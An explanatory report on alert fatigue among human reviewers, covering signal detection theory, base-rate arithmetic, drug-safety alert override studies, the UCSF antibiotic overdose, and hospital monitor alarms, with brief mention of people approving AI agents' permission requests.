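# Alert fatigue and the quality of human answers under heavy query loads

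## What a query is and why answers can get worse

Alert fatigue means that people respond less well to warnings when they receive many of them. Doctors experience it with prescribing software, nurses with bedside monitors and security analysts with intrusion alarms. The same concern now applies to people who supervise artificial intelligence (AI). For instance, a coding agent may ask a developer's permission before it runs a risky command, but this protects nobody if the developer has stopped reading the requests. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, objects that the Act does not address whether the people doing this work will have the skills, attention or motivation for it, or how long they can keep it up.

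Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, noted that people routinely blamed alert fatigue for ignored warnings even though the concept was poorly defined, and that its different meanings call for different fixes. A tired reader, a reader with many other tasks and a reader who has correctly learned that the warnings are worthless may all click the same button, so we need separate terms to tell these cases apart.

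A query is any alert, alarm, flagged item or request for approval that calls for a person's judgement, and the reviewer is the person who gives it. Suppose a doorkeeper at a bar checks 500 people's identity cards in one evening, and 5 of the cards are fake. Each card is a query, and the doorkeeper is the reviewer. The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 1%. The doorkeeper turns away 4 of the 5 people with fake cards and, by mistake, 6 of the 495 with genuine ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops, here 80%. Answer quality is how often the reviewer is right, measured separately for harmful and harmless items, here 80% for the fake cards and 98.8% for the genuine ones. The approval rate is the share of all items that the reviewer approves, here 490 out of 500, or 98%, including the one fake card that the doorkeeper missed.

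Suppose also that a scanner at the door beeps at suspicious cards. It beeps at 4 of the fakes and 36 genuine cards, and the doorkeeper admits 32 of those 40 people anyway. The override rate, the share of alerts that the reviewer dismisses or acts against, is then 80%. A rate this high doesn't necessarily mean the doorkeeper was careless. If the 8 cards refused after a beep included all 4 fakes that set off the scanner, every override was correct, and the only fake admitted that evening was one the scanner didn't flag.

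### Four outcomes and one threshold

Psychologists describe such judgements with signal detection theory, which grew out of early work on radar. It sorts every answer into one of four outcomes. Stopping a harmful item is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Stopping a harmless item is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection, a confusing name because the item is accepted. A machine's mistaken warning is often called a false alarm too, but "false alert" is clearer because the person who receives one may or may not make a false alarm in response.

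Every card shows some evidence of being fake, such as blurred print or a photograph that does not quite match. Fakes show more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some genuine cards look worse than some fakes. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and describes how well the reviewer can tell fakes from genuine cards. The reviewer also has a threshold, the amount of evidence at which he or she acts. Better lighting at the door raises d′, while a visit from the licensing inspector lowers the threshold without changing d′. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that as long as d′ stays fixed, misses cannot fall without a rise in false alarms.

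A catch rate can therefore fall for two different reasons, and the rate alone does not show which one applies. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how to distinguish them using false alarms. If d′ shrinks, hits fall and false alarms rise. If the threshold becomes stricter, hits and false alarms both fall. The test does not work when false alarms are already close to zero, because they can hardly fall further.

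There is also a best place for the threshold. Let p be the base rate, and let β be the likelihood ratio at the threshold: how many times likelier that much evidence is from a harmful item than from a harmless one. Stopping a harmful item, instead of passing it, gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. Passing a harmless item, instead of stopping it, gains the value of a correct rejection and avoids the cost of a false alarm. A reviewer who wants the best average result weighs each of these gains by the probability, given the evidence, that the item is harmful or harmless, and stops the item when the first product is larger. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a formula:

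β = ((1 − p) / p) × ((value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss))

All four values and costs are positive numbers. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give the same rule in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, but they treat costs as negative rewards, so their version has minus signs where this one has plus signs.

The first factor does most of the work when harm is rare. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, bell-shaped evidence and equal stakes on both sides, so that the second factor is 1:

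| Base rate | Best β | Harmful items missed | Harmless items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.3% | 0.0004% |

The reviewer in every row is fresh, rational and equally skilled; only the rarity of harm differs. A doorkeeper who kept the even-odds threshold when 1% of cards were fake would still catch 84% of the fakes, but would turn away about 16 people with genuine cards for each fake presented.

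Whether those misses count as bad answers depends on the stakes. If the two terms for harmful items add up to 99 times the two terms for harmless ones, they offset the 1% base rate, so the best β returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%. But the stakes often fall on different people. The doorkeeper has the argument with the insulted customer, while the owner loses the licence. A reviewer can therefore be rational by his or her own stakes and much too lenient by the employer's. Sharper evidence also raises the catch rate. At a base rate of 1% and equal stakes, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lifts the catch rate at the best β from 10% to 49%, and a d′ of 4 takes it to 80%.

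In laboratory studies, people usually move the threshold in the right direction when the base rate changes, but not as far as the formula recommends. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt it to payoffs either, so a memo about how serious misses are may change answers less than the formula implies. The direction of the base-rate effect is well established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from visual-search experiments and found a large shift toward answering "absent" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID detection, likewise found that people were readier to accept IDs when fakes were rarer, while d′ did not change.

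### The arithmetic of rare events

Rarity also spoils the alerts themselves. Suppose that a detector screens 100,000 items, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its sensitivity is 99%, in the medical sense of the share of harmful items that it flags (psychologists, confusingly, use the same word for d′). Its specificity, the share of harmless items that it leaves alone, is 95%. Of the 100 harmful items it flags 99. Of the 99,900 harmless items it flags 5%, which makes 4,995. The reviewer receives 5,094 alerts, and the share of them that are true, the positive predictive value, is

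99 / (99 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

So a detector that sounds excellent on paper raises about 50 false alarms for each true one. The assumed base rate is plausible, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalizing it as an obstacle to sorting security alerts. They also cite a measurement from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

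The same arithmetic indicates that improvement has to come from higher specificity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alerts only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase that share to 9%, and specificity has to reach 99.9% before about half of the alerts are true.

For a reviewer who sees only flagged items, p in the threshold formula is 1.9%, not the 0.1% that applies to all items. Although the detector has greatly improved the odds, the best β at equal stakes is still about 50. To meet that threshold, the reviewer needs evidence that the detector has not already used, so rereading the score that triggered the alert does not help.

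### Six causes of poor answers

At least six mechanisms can make answers worse, and several can affect one reviewer at once. Different mechanisms need different remedies. "Better queries", for example, can mean alerts that are more often true or queries that come with clearer evidence.

| Cause | Fewer queries | Better queries | Novelty | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | Helps | Helps if each takes less effort to judge | No help | Helps until the load returns |
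| Habituation | Helps if the repeats go | Little help | Helps | May help if the signal stops too |
| Learned distrust (cry-wolf effect) | Helps only if false alerts go | Helps | Brief help at most | No help |
| Threshold shift under low base rates | Helps only if harmless items go | Helps | No help | No help |
| Vigilance decrement | May make it worse | Helps if signals stand out more | May help by breaking the monotony | Helps |
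| Automation bias | Little help | Helps if evidence replaces the verdict | No help | Little help |

Cognitive overload means having more to judge than time or attention allows. If it is the cause, answers should get worse at busy moments and on complicated items, then recover once the queue shortens. False alerts add to the overload, but a hundred true alarms in one minute would be enough to cause it. Overload can also result in no answer at all, which is why Ndichu and colleagues separately measure the share of alerts on which an analyst never reaches a decision. A system that sends its difficult cases to a person has to account for this limit. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns against the "false comfort of routing that assumes a tireless reviewer".

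In habituation, which clinical writers call desensitization, a person's response to a signal weakens with repetition. It depends on how many times the person has been exposed to the same signal, sometimes over months, and hardly at all on their current load. Response to a new alert should start high and then fall, and changing the alert's sound or layout should raise it again. Ancker and colleagues tested overload against habituation in clinic records and found signs only of overload, but field data often fit both. They describe a randomized trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent people public-health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Ancker and colleagues treat this result as evidence for overload, but people who received more messages also had more opportunity to get used to them. Only a design that varied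 repetition while holding volume constant would separate the two explanations.

People can learn to distrust alerts even when they aren't rushed and the same signal isn't repeated. A doorkeeper whose scanner has been wrong nine times out of ten discounts the next beep, consciously or not. Ancker and colleagues connect this to probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as acting has paid off. Matching comes naturally, but it is a poor strategy. If 10% of alerts are true and the reviewer can't tell which, acting on 10% of them catches only 10% of the harm, and nine-tenths of that effort still goes to false alerts. Depending on the stakes, acting on all of them or on none would be better. On this account, people respond to an alert according to its track record, so deleting true and false alerts in equal proportion wouldn't change their response. A new sound might get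 more attention for a few days, until the reviewer has learned its record too.

A threshold shift looks similar to distrust from outside, because in both cases the reviewer has learned that most items are harmless. But distrust attaches to a particular source of warnings, whereas the threshold can shift without a machine, as it will for a doorkeeper who has no scanner and sees one fake a month. In a pure threshold shift, hits and false alarms fall together while d′ stays the same. Neither a holiday nor cutting the queue at random changes the base rate, so neither should reverse the shift. Caruso and colleagues report that scarcity can move the threshold the other way when people sort borderline items one at a time without feedback, so that they begin to count milder cases as belonging to the rare category.

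The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer someone does a monotonous watching task. Mackworth first reported it in people who watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which people watch a stream of images, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and report the roughly one in ten that lasts 1,120. Performance drops within three minutes. Researchers can produce the drop several times in one session, which suggests that people recover between blocks. The case for rest depends on that recovery. Many researchers have interpreted the decrement as a loss of sensitivity (d′). Skinner and Giesbrecht doubt that the classic experiments can support this, because watchers in them raise so few false alarms that a stricter threshold for reporting would look the same as a loss of sensitivity.

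Here the usual advice to send fewer queries can backfire, because monitoring becomes more boring when there is less to do. Hallsworth observes that the same person can, on the same day, be burdened by having too much to verify and lose vigilance from having too little to do, and that these problems call for almost opposite responses.

Finally, automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The fake card that got past a quiet scanner may be an example, if the doorkeeper took silence for clearance and did not look at the photograph. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to the problem by treating the machine's error as the signal. An overseer can be poor at noticing errors, or can notice them but be reluctant to report them. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a recommendation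 affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, so the analyst's judgement of the case is mixed with their judgement of the recommendation. The reviewer's mistakes should therefore tend to match the machine's, even when the reviewer is well rested and has few queries to answer. Better queries would present the evidence and withhold the machine's verdict until the person has formed a view.

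### Why approval and override rates mislead

Organizations usually know their approval and override rates, because the software logs every click. Neither number measures answer quality. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. So, on average, does a reviewer who refuses one request in a hundred at random, and that reviewer's catch rate is 1%. A rubber-stamping reviewer, who approves without examining anything, reaches 100% and so differs from the perfect one by a single percentage point. The general relation is

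approval rate = p × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

which leaves two unknowns in one equation even for someone who knows p. At a base rate of 1%, an approval rate of 99% is compatible with every catch rate from 0 to 100%.

Override rates have the same defect. Of the 5,094 alerts in the worked example, a perfect reviewer overrides 4,995, or 98%. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates between 49% and 96% for clinical alerts, and add that many overrides are appropriate because the clinician knows things about the patient that the structured record lacks. Nobody had graded the overrides in their data, so they declined to conclude that a lower override rate would mean fewer bad decisions. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If a developer's approval rate climbs from 95% to 99% over a year, the requests may have become safer, or the developer may have learned which ones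 are safe or stopped reading them.

Even overall accuracy can hide a collapse in decision quality. Ndichu and colleagues define the loss of decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, an analyst who started with perfect accuracy and ended up dismissing every item would lose only a tenth of a percentage point by this measure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, and a log of clicks cannot establish that impact.

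Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing the right answers independently of the reviewer, and one way to do this is to plant test items. Estimating a catch rate of about 80% to within 8 percentage points takes roughly 100 harmful items. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that many would turn up in about 100,000 ordinary queries, whereas an organization can plant them in a week. But adding 100 harmful test items to 10,000 ordinary queries raises the share of harmful ones from 0.1% to about 1.1%. According to the threshold formula, a reviewer who senses the change will grow more suspicious, so the test will overstate the catch rate on an ordinary day.

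In independent re-grading, a second person judges a sample of the same items without seeing the first answers. This does not change the reviewer's expectations. The sample must include both approved items, where the misses are, and refused items, where the false alarms are. The false alarms are needed to tell whether a falling catch rate comes from a lower d′ or a stricter threshold. Re-grading takes a lot of labour. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful items, the second grader must check about 5,000 approved items to find a single miss.

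## Drug-safety alerts in electronic prescribing

Medical researchers have done this kind of re-grading for drug-safety alerts by reviewing patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts. The alerts come from clinical decision support, software that checks each new prescription against the patient's other medicines, recorded allergies, age and, in some systems, kidney tests. An interaction alert fires if the database lists the new drug and a current one as a harmful pair. An allergy alert fires if the new drug, or a close chemical relative, matches an allergy on file. An alert can be useless even when the match is correct, because the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years or the allergy on file may be a mistake.

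*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interruptive alerts, which break into the doctor's work, from passive ones, which are icons or flags that the doctor has to seek out. The typical interruptive alert is a box that names the hazard. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by going ahead. Systems often prompt the doctor for a reason for the override. The most common replies are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). Some of these doctors are following the alert's advice, for example by ordering the recommended blood test when they prescribe two drugs that interact, but the software still logs an override.

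### How often clinicians override

The range of 49% to 96% that Ancker and colleagues cite comes from van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of 17 publications, according to Pharmaceutical Press. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

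Override rates may also be rising. PsychiatryOnline cites an assessment in which physicians overrode 83% of allergy alerts in 2004 and nearly 88% in 2013. The figures alone don't show why the rate increased.

### Volume, repetition and time

Ancker and colleagues tried to find out what affects these rates, using records from January 2010 to June 2013 from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 112 primary-care clinicians in the data, 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners, received 1,266,325 clinical reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. A reminder usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's chart, and recommended something like a vaccination or a cholesterol test. The drug alerts concerned interactions and allergies. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

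The test for overload compared clinicians with one another. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative decrease in the acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. Reminders counted as repeats if the same clinician had received the same reminder about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% relative decrease in the acceptance rate.

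The 30% drop in acceptance may reflect limited time rather than clinicians giving up. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. At 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the number accepted per visit falls by only about 8%. This fits a clinician who has time to act on a roughly fixed number of reminders, however many the software shows. The clinician is still overloaded, but the extra reminder mostly displaces another one. Whether patients are worse off depends on which reminders clinicians accepted, and nobody assessed those.

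The number of patients or visits per year had no detectable effect, but a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed clinicians were, and the records did not cover time pressure or interruptions. Contrary to the overload account, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, 1.9 times as many for each additional alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this result. If so, such differences could also account for part of the 30%.

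The test for habituation was whether acceptance of a new reminder peaked early and then declined. Only six new reminders had enough data. One, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65, followed this pattern, but patients who came in late in the season may already have had the injection elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year and may have stopped noticing the format long before any of the six was launched.

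Ancker and colleagues contrast their result with a randomized study by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response to an alert asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. A response rate that starts at 50% has more room to fall than one that starts near 20%, as with a reminder. The decline doesn't prove habituation, because doctors may have learned over those months that few of their patients qualified.

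Doctors' own accounts suggest habituation. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospitals, and one said that "you just click through them automatically". Some had stopped doing this after a mistake or a change of role, but gradually started again. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour, dismissed it without reading further and did not feel fatigued. It is unclear from the interviews whether this was skill or inattention, because a doctor who missed something important may never have found out.

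The New York data are much less informative about drug alerts than about reminders, because clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts and the median clinician accepted none. With acceptance so close to zero, the data could not have shown much of a drop from volume, repetition or anything else. The estimate for repeats was in the same direction as for reminders, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians did, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%. Acceptance could be this low because clinicians ignore every alert or because the alerts almost never apply.

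### Whether the overrides were wrong

Someone has to grade the answers to tell those possibilities apart. Nanji and colleagues did so for more than 157,000 alerts that 1,718 outpatient providers in the Boston area received. The providers overrode 52% of them, and 53% of the overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. Both rates vary widely by alert type, as Poly and colleagues show in their review. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the graders judged inappropriate.

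| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulary (suggests a drug from the approved list) | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Of the alerts they overrode, they were right about nearly all the allergy alerts and wrong about nearly all the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference.

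A later study by Nanji and colleagues found similar results among hospital inpatients. Clinicians in the study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. The study used an older system that the institution had built itself, so these proportions may not apply to commercial software.

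It is harder to tell how often overrides of interaction alerts are appropriate. The graders approved 12% of them in the outpatient study and 62% in the inpatient one. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that about 90% of interaction alerts in intensive care were overridden and that 84% of those overrides were appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Graders within a study usually agreed closely, with a kappa (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97. But each team wrote its own criteria, and graders can agree closely even when the criteria are wrong. Hospitals also differ in which interactions they flag, so some of the variation between studies must be real.

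Evidence about harm is scarcer. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events (injuries from medicines), and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, five of 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. The link is plausible, but these studies were observational. Sicker patients take more drugs, set off more alerts and suffer more injuries regardless of how the doctor responds to the alerts. Graders who can see in the chart that a patient was harmed may also be more likely to judge the override inappropriate.

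Miller and colleagues, whose study Ancker and colleagues cite, did find a link between alert volume and wrong answers. They had experts identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor they found associated with a wrong override was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Because experts judged whether the overrides were appropriate, this is better evidence than any fall in alert acceptance that noncritical alerts lower the quality of answers.

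### Whether high override rates prove fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning an explicit rule for deciding whether it is present. Only one review had one, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Most of this literature has therefore counted either alerts, the suspected cause, or overrides, without establishing that one led to the other.

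Ray and colleagues also suggest that if fatigue were the main cause, doctors would dismiss every type of alert at about the same rate, and the most relevant type would have the most wrong overrides. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient data, override rates ranged from 24% to 85% across alert types. Doctors gave some of their worst answers to interaction alerts, yet overrode them less often than allergy alerts. Ray and colleagues infer that doctors may have underestimated interactions in particular, through misjudgement or because the alerts were badly designed. If so, stating the danger more clearly would help more than shortening the list of alerts, which could remove warnings that patients need.

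The check is useful but not decisive, because fatigue could also produce unequal rates. A tired doctor can still recognise a duplicate-drug alert at a glance and deal with it properly, while dismissing the types that take effort to judge.

Their proposed measure is stricter and requires a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. None of the evidence above meets it. Ancker and colleagues followed responses over time but did not grade them, and the trial-recruitment result is also a fall in responses whose quality is unknown. The Boston figures show how appropriate overrides were for each type of alert, but not whether appropriate responses declined over time. High override rates are therefore consistent with fatigue but do not demonstrate it. Even the stricter measure would miss a doctor who learned from colleagues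 to dismiss alerts and so never had a better baseline.

### The overdose at UCSF

That seems to have happened in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), when its children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician there, centered a book on the error, as he explains in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

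A boy with a rare genetic disease, who routinely took the antibiotic Septra, had come in for a colonoscopy. A pharmacist told the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, which was one pill. According to Salber in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the system kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, and the original order had been in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but the software recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram, or one pill for every kilogram the boy weighed.

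In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter describes how the software caught an overdose and alerted the resident, who clicked out of the alert. It then alerted the pharmacist, who did the same. Colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). Wachter adds that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. These are totals for the whole staff, so they don't show how many either person had faced that day.

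A robot, rather than a pharmacist, then processed the order. The pills reached a nurse who was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed the full dose, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the pills. He later complained of tingling and felt "numb all over" (The Hospitalist, *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, 2016). Hours after the dose he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

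The failures in this case had different causes, though people often cite it as an example of alert fatigue. The resident distrusted the alerts because of what her colleagues had told her, so she need not have been tired or overloaded. The pharmacist may have clicked through the alert because of overload, habituation or distrust, and it is unclear from these accounts which. The nurse had no alert to dismiss. She suspected the dose was wrong but trusted the scanner over her own judgment, which is automation bias. The scanner could only check the pills against the order, which was itself wrong. Fewer false alerts might have helped the resident and pharmacist catch the error, but the nurse needed someone she could easily ask.

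### Removing, ranking and blocking

Wachter's remedy is to review alerts one by one and remove any that people always click out of. The Boston data show the risk of choosing by override rate. Kidney alerts had a slightly higher override rate than allergy alerts, so they would be removed first, although doctors were wrong about most of the kidney alerts they dismissed. Poly and colleagues would start instead with duplicate-drug, allergy and formulary alerts, whose overrides graders more often approved. Removing allergy alerts still needs care, because a rare allergic reaction can kill, and the 8% of allergy overrides that were wrong could matter more than the rest put together.

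Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if people pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after such a clean-up. If pharmacists had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital deleted 50 that they always overrode, they would then accept 7 of 50, an override rate of 86%, without changing any of their answers.

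Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeated alerts for the same patient, and their data can help identify which ones. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had first accepted it. Silencing a drug alert after its first override would therefore lose about one acceptance per thousand repeats, whereas silencing it after an acceptance would lose about four in ten. But if the first override was a mistake, as most overrides of the Boston kidney and interaction alerts were, silencing the alert would remove later prompts to correct it. A safer version would bring the alert back when the dose or the patient's test results change.

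The best evidence that fewer alerts can protect patients comes from a trial in nine intensive care units in the Netherlands. The units switched, at randomly assigned times, to software that showed only the interaction alerts that carried a high risk for intensive-care patients. After adjustment, the rate at which patients received high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give. The trial measured which drugs patients received, which is much more closely tied to harm than how clinicians respond to alerts. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four gained a short list of alerts, so the 12% reduction combines the effect of removing lower-risk alerts with the effect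 of introducing high-risk ones.

Adding a few well-chosen alerts can help by itself. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacies, describes a programme that targeted eight dangerous drug pairs. Pharmacies dispensed these pairs together 21.3 times per 10,000 prescriptions in the month before the alert began, and 14.7 times afterwards. In a randomized trial of alerts based on laboratory results, 33% of the targeted prescriptions were for the wrong dose or a drug the patient should have avoided, compared with 49% under usual care. Both results suggest that clinicians still read at least some alerts.

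Severity tiers are meant to reduce clutter while keeping the valuable alerts. AHRQ PSNet recommends presenting alerts differently by severity and interrupting the clinician only for severe ones. The milder alerts then become passive, and the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed often failed to notice passive alerts. A tier system therefore depends on sorting alerts correctly, because moving one to a lower tier may amount to switching it off. A hospital can also sort alerts by recipient. A review of several approaches, summarized by AHRQ PSNet, concluded that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most successful way to reduce fatigue. At UCSF, the prescriber and the pharmacist had received the same kind of warning in turn, and both dismissed it.

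Fear of lawsuits slows efforts to reduce alert fatigue. Developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because a court might hold them liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. Unnecessary alerts burden clinicians and patients rather than developers.

For the top tier, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks the order, instead of a soft stop, which only warns. Strom and colleagues tested something in between on nearly 2,000 clinicians, for prescriptions that combined warfarin with the antibiotic in the UCSF case, a pairing that can cause serious bleeding. Their "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that 57.2% of these alerts had the desired result, meaning that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. More than two in five therefore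 failed despite the inconvenience. The trial produced only 342 alerts across both groups, fewer than one for every five clinicians, and a block that clinicians met every day might soon work less well.

The block also caused harm. According to The People's Pharmacy, some patients went up to three days without medication they needed because the prescriber got distracted after the interruption. In signal detection terms, these blocks were false alarms, but each would have counted as a success in the acceptance rate.

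## Patient-monitor alarms in hospitals

A bedside monitor often alerts a nurse who is in another room with another patient, while prescribing software interrupts a doctor already at the screen. The nurse has no order to cancel or confirm, so researchers seldom report an override rate for monitor alarms. Instead, they record whether a nurse comes and how long it takes.

A monitor tracks heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen). An alarm goes off when a reading stays outside its set limits for a few seconds. In 2013, the default limits in UCSF's adult intensive care units were 50 and 130 beats per minute for heart rate and 90% for oxygen saturation (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). Monitors also run software that checks for dangerous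 heart rhythms, and they raise technical alarms when a sensor comes loose. The most urgent alarms beep until someone silences them, while the least urgent appear only as text.

Changing a monitor's alarm limit can involve a trade-off between fewer alarms and patient safety. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, describes a randomized trial that compared an oxygen limit of 85% with the standard 90%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen.

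### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

In hospitals, a "false alarm" is an alarm for a problem the patient doesn't have. A patient brushing his teeth, for example, can disturb the electrodes enough to set one off. Other alarms are true but need no action, for instance when the patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers by itself.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured how many alarms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were valid and how many were actionable. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's state, and a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In the intensive care unit, 76% of alarms about patients' condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary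 ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. The ward's monitors raised 266 heart-rate alarms, of which 87% were valid and none were actionable.

Wider limits or a short delay before the alarm sounded might have prevented most of those heart-rate alarms. Better sensors would not have, because the readings were correct. A delay could remove many alarms, since most are brief. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Paine and colleagues report that in the oxygen trial, a 15-second delay would have cut alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but staff would have learned of sudden, severe drops later.

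Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at UCSF, with 77 beds, for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious types of heart rhythm against the other signals recorded at the same moment. An alarm for a stopped heart was false, for instance, if the patient's blood pressure was still pulsing.

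The team judged 88.8% of these alarms to be false. It did not grade oxygen or blood-pressure alarms, so the figure doesn't cover them. Many of the true alarms were also of little use. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

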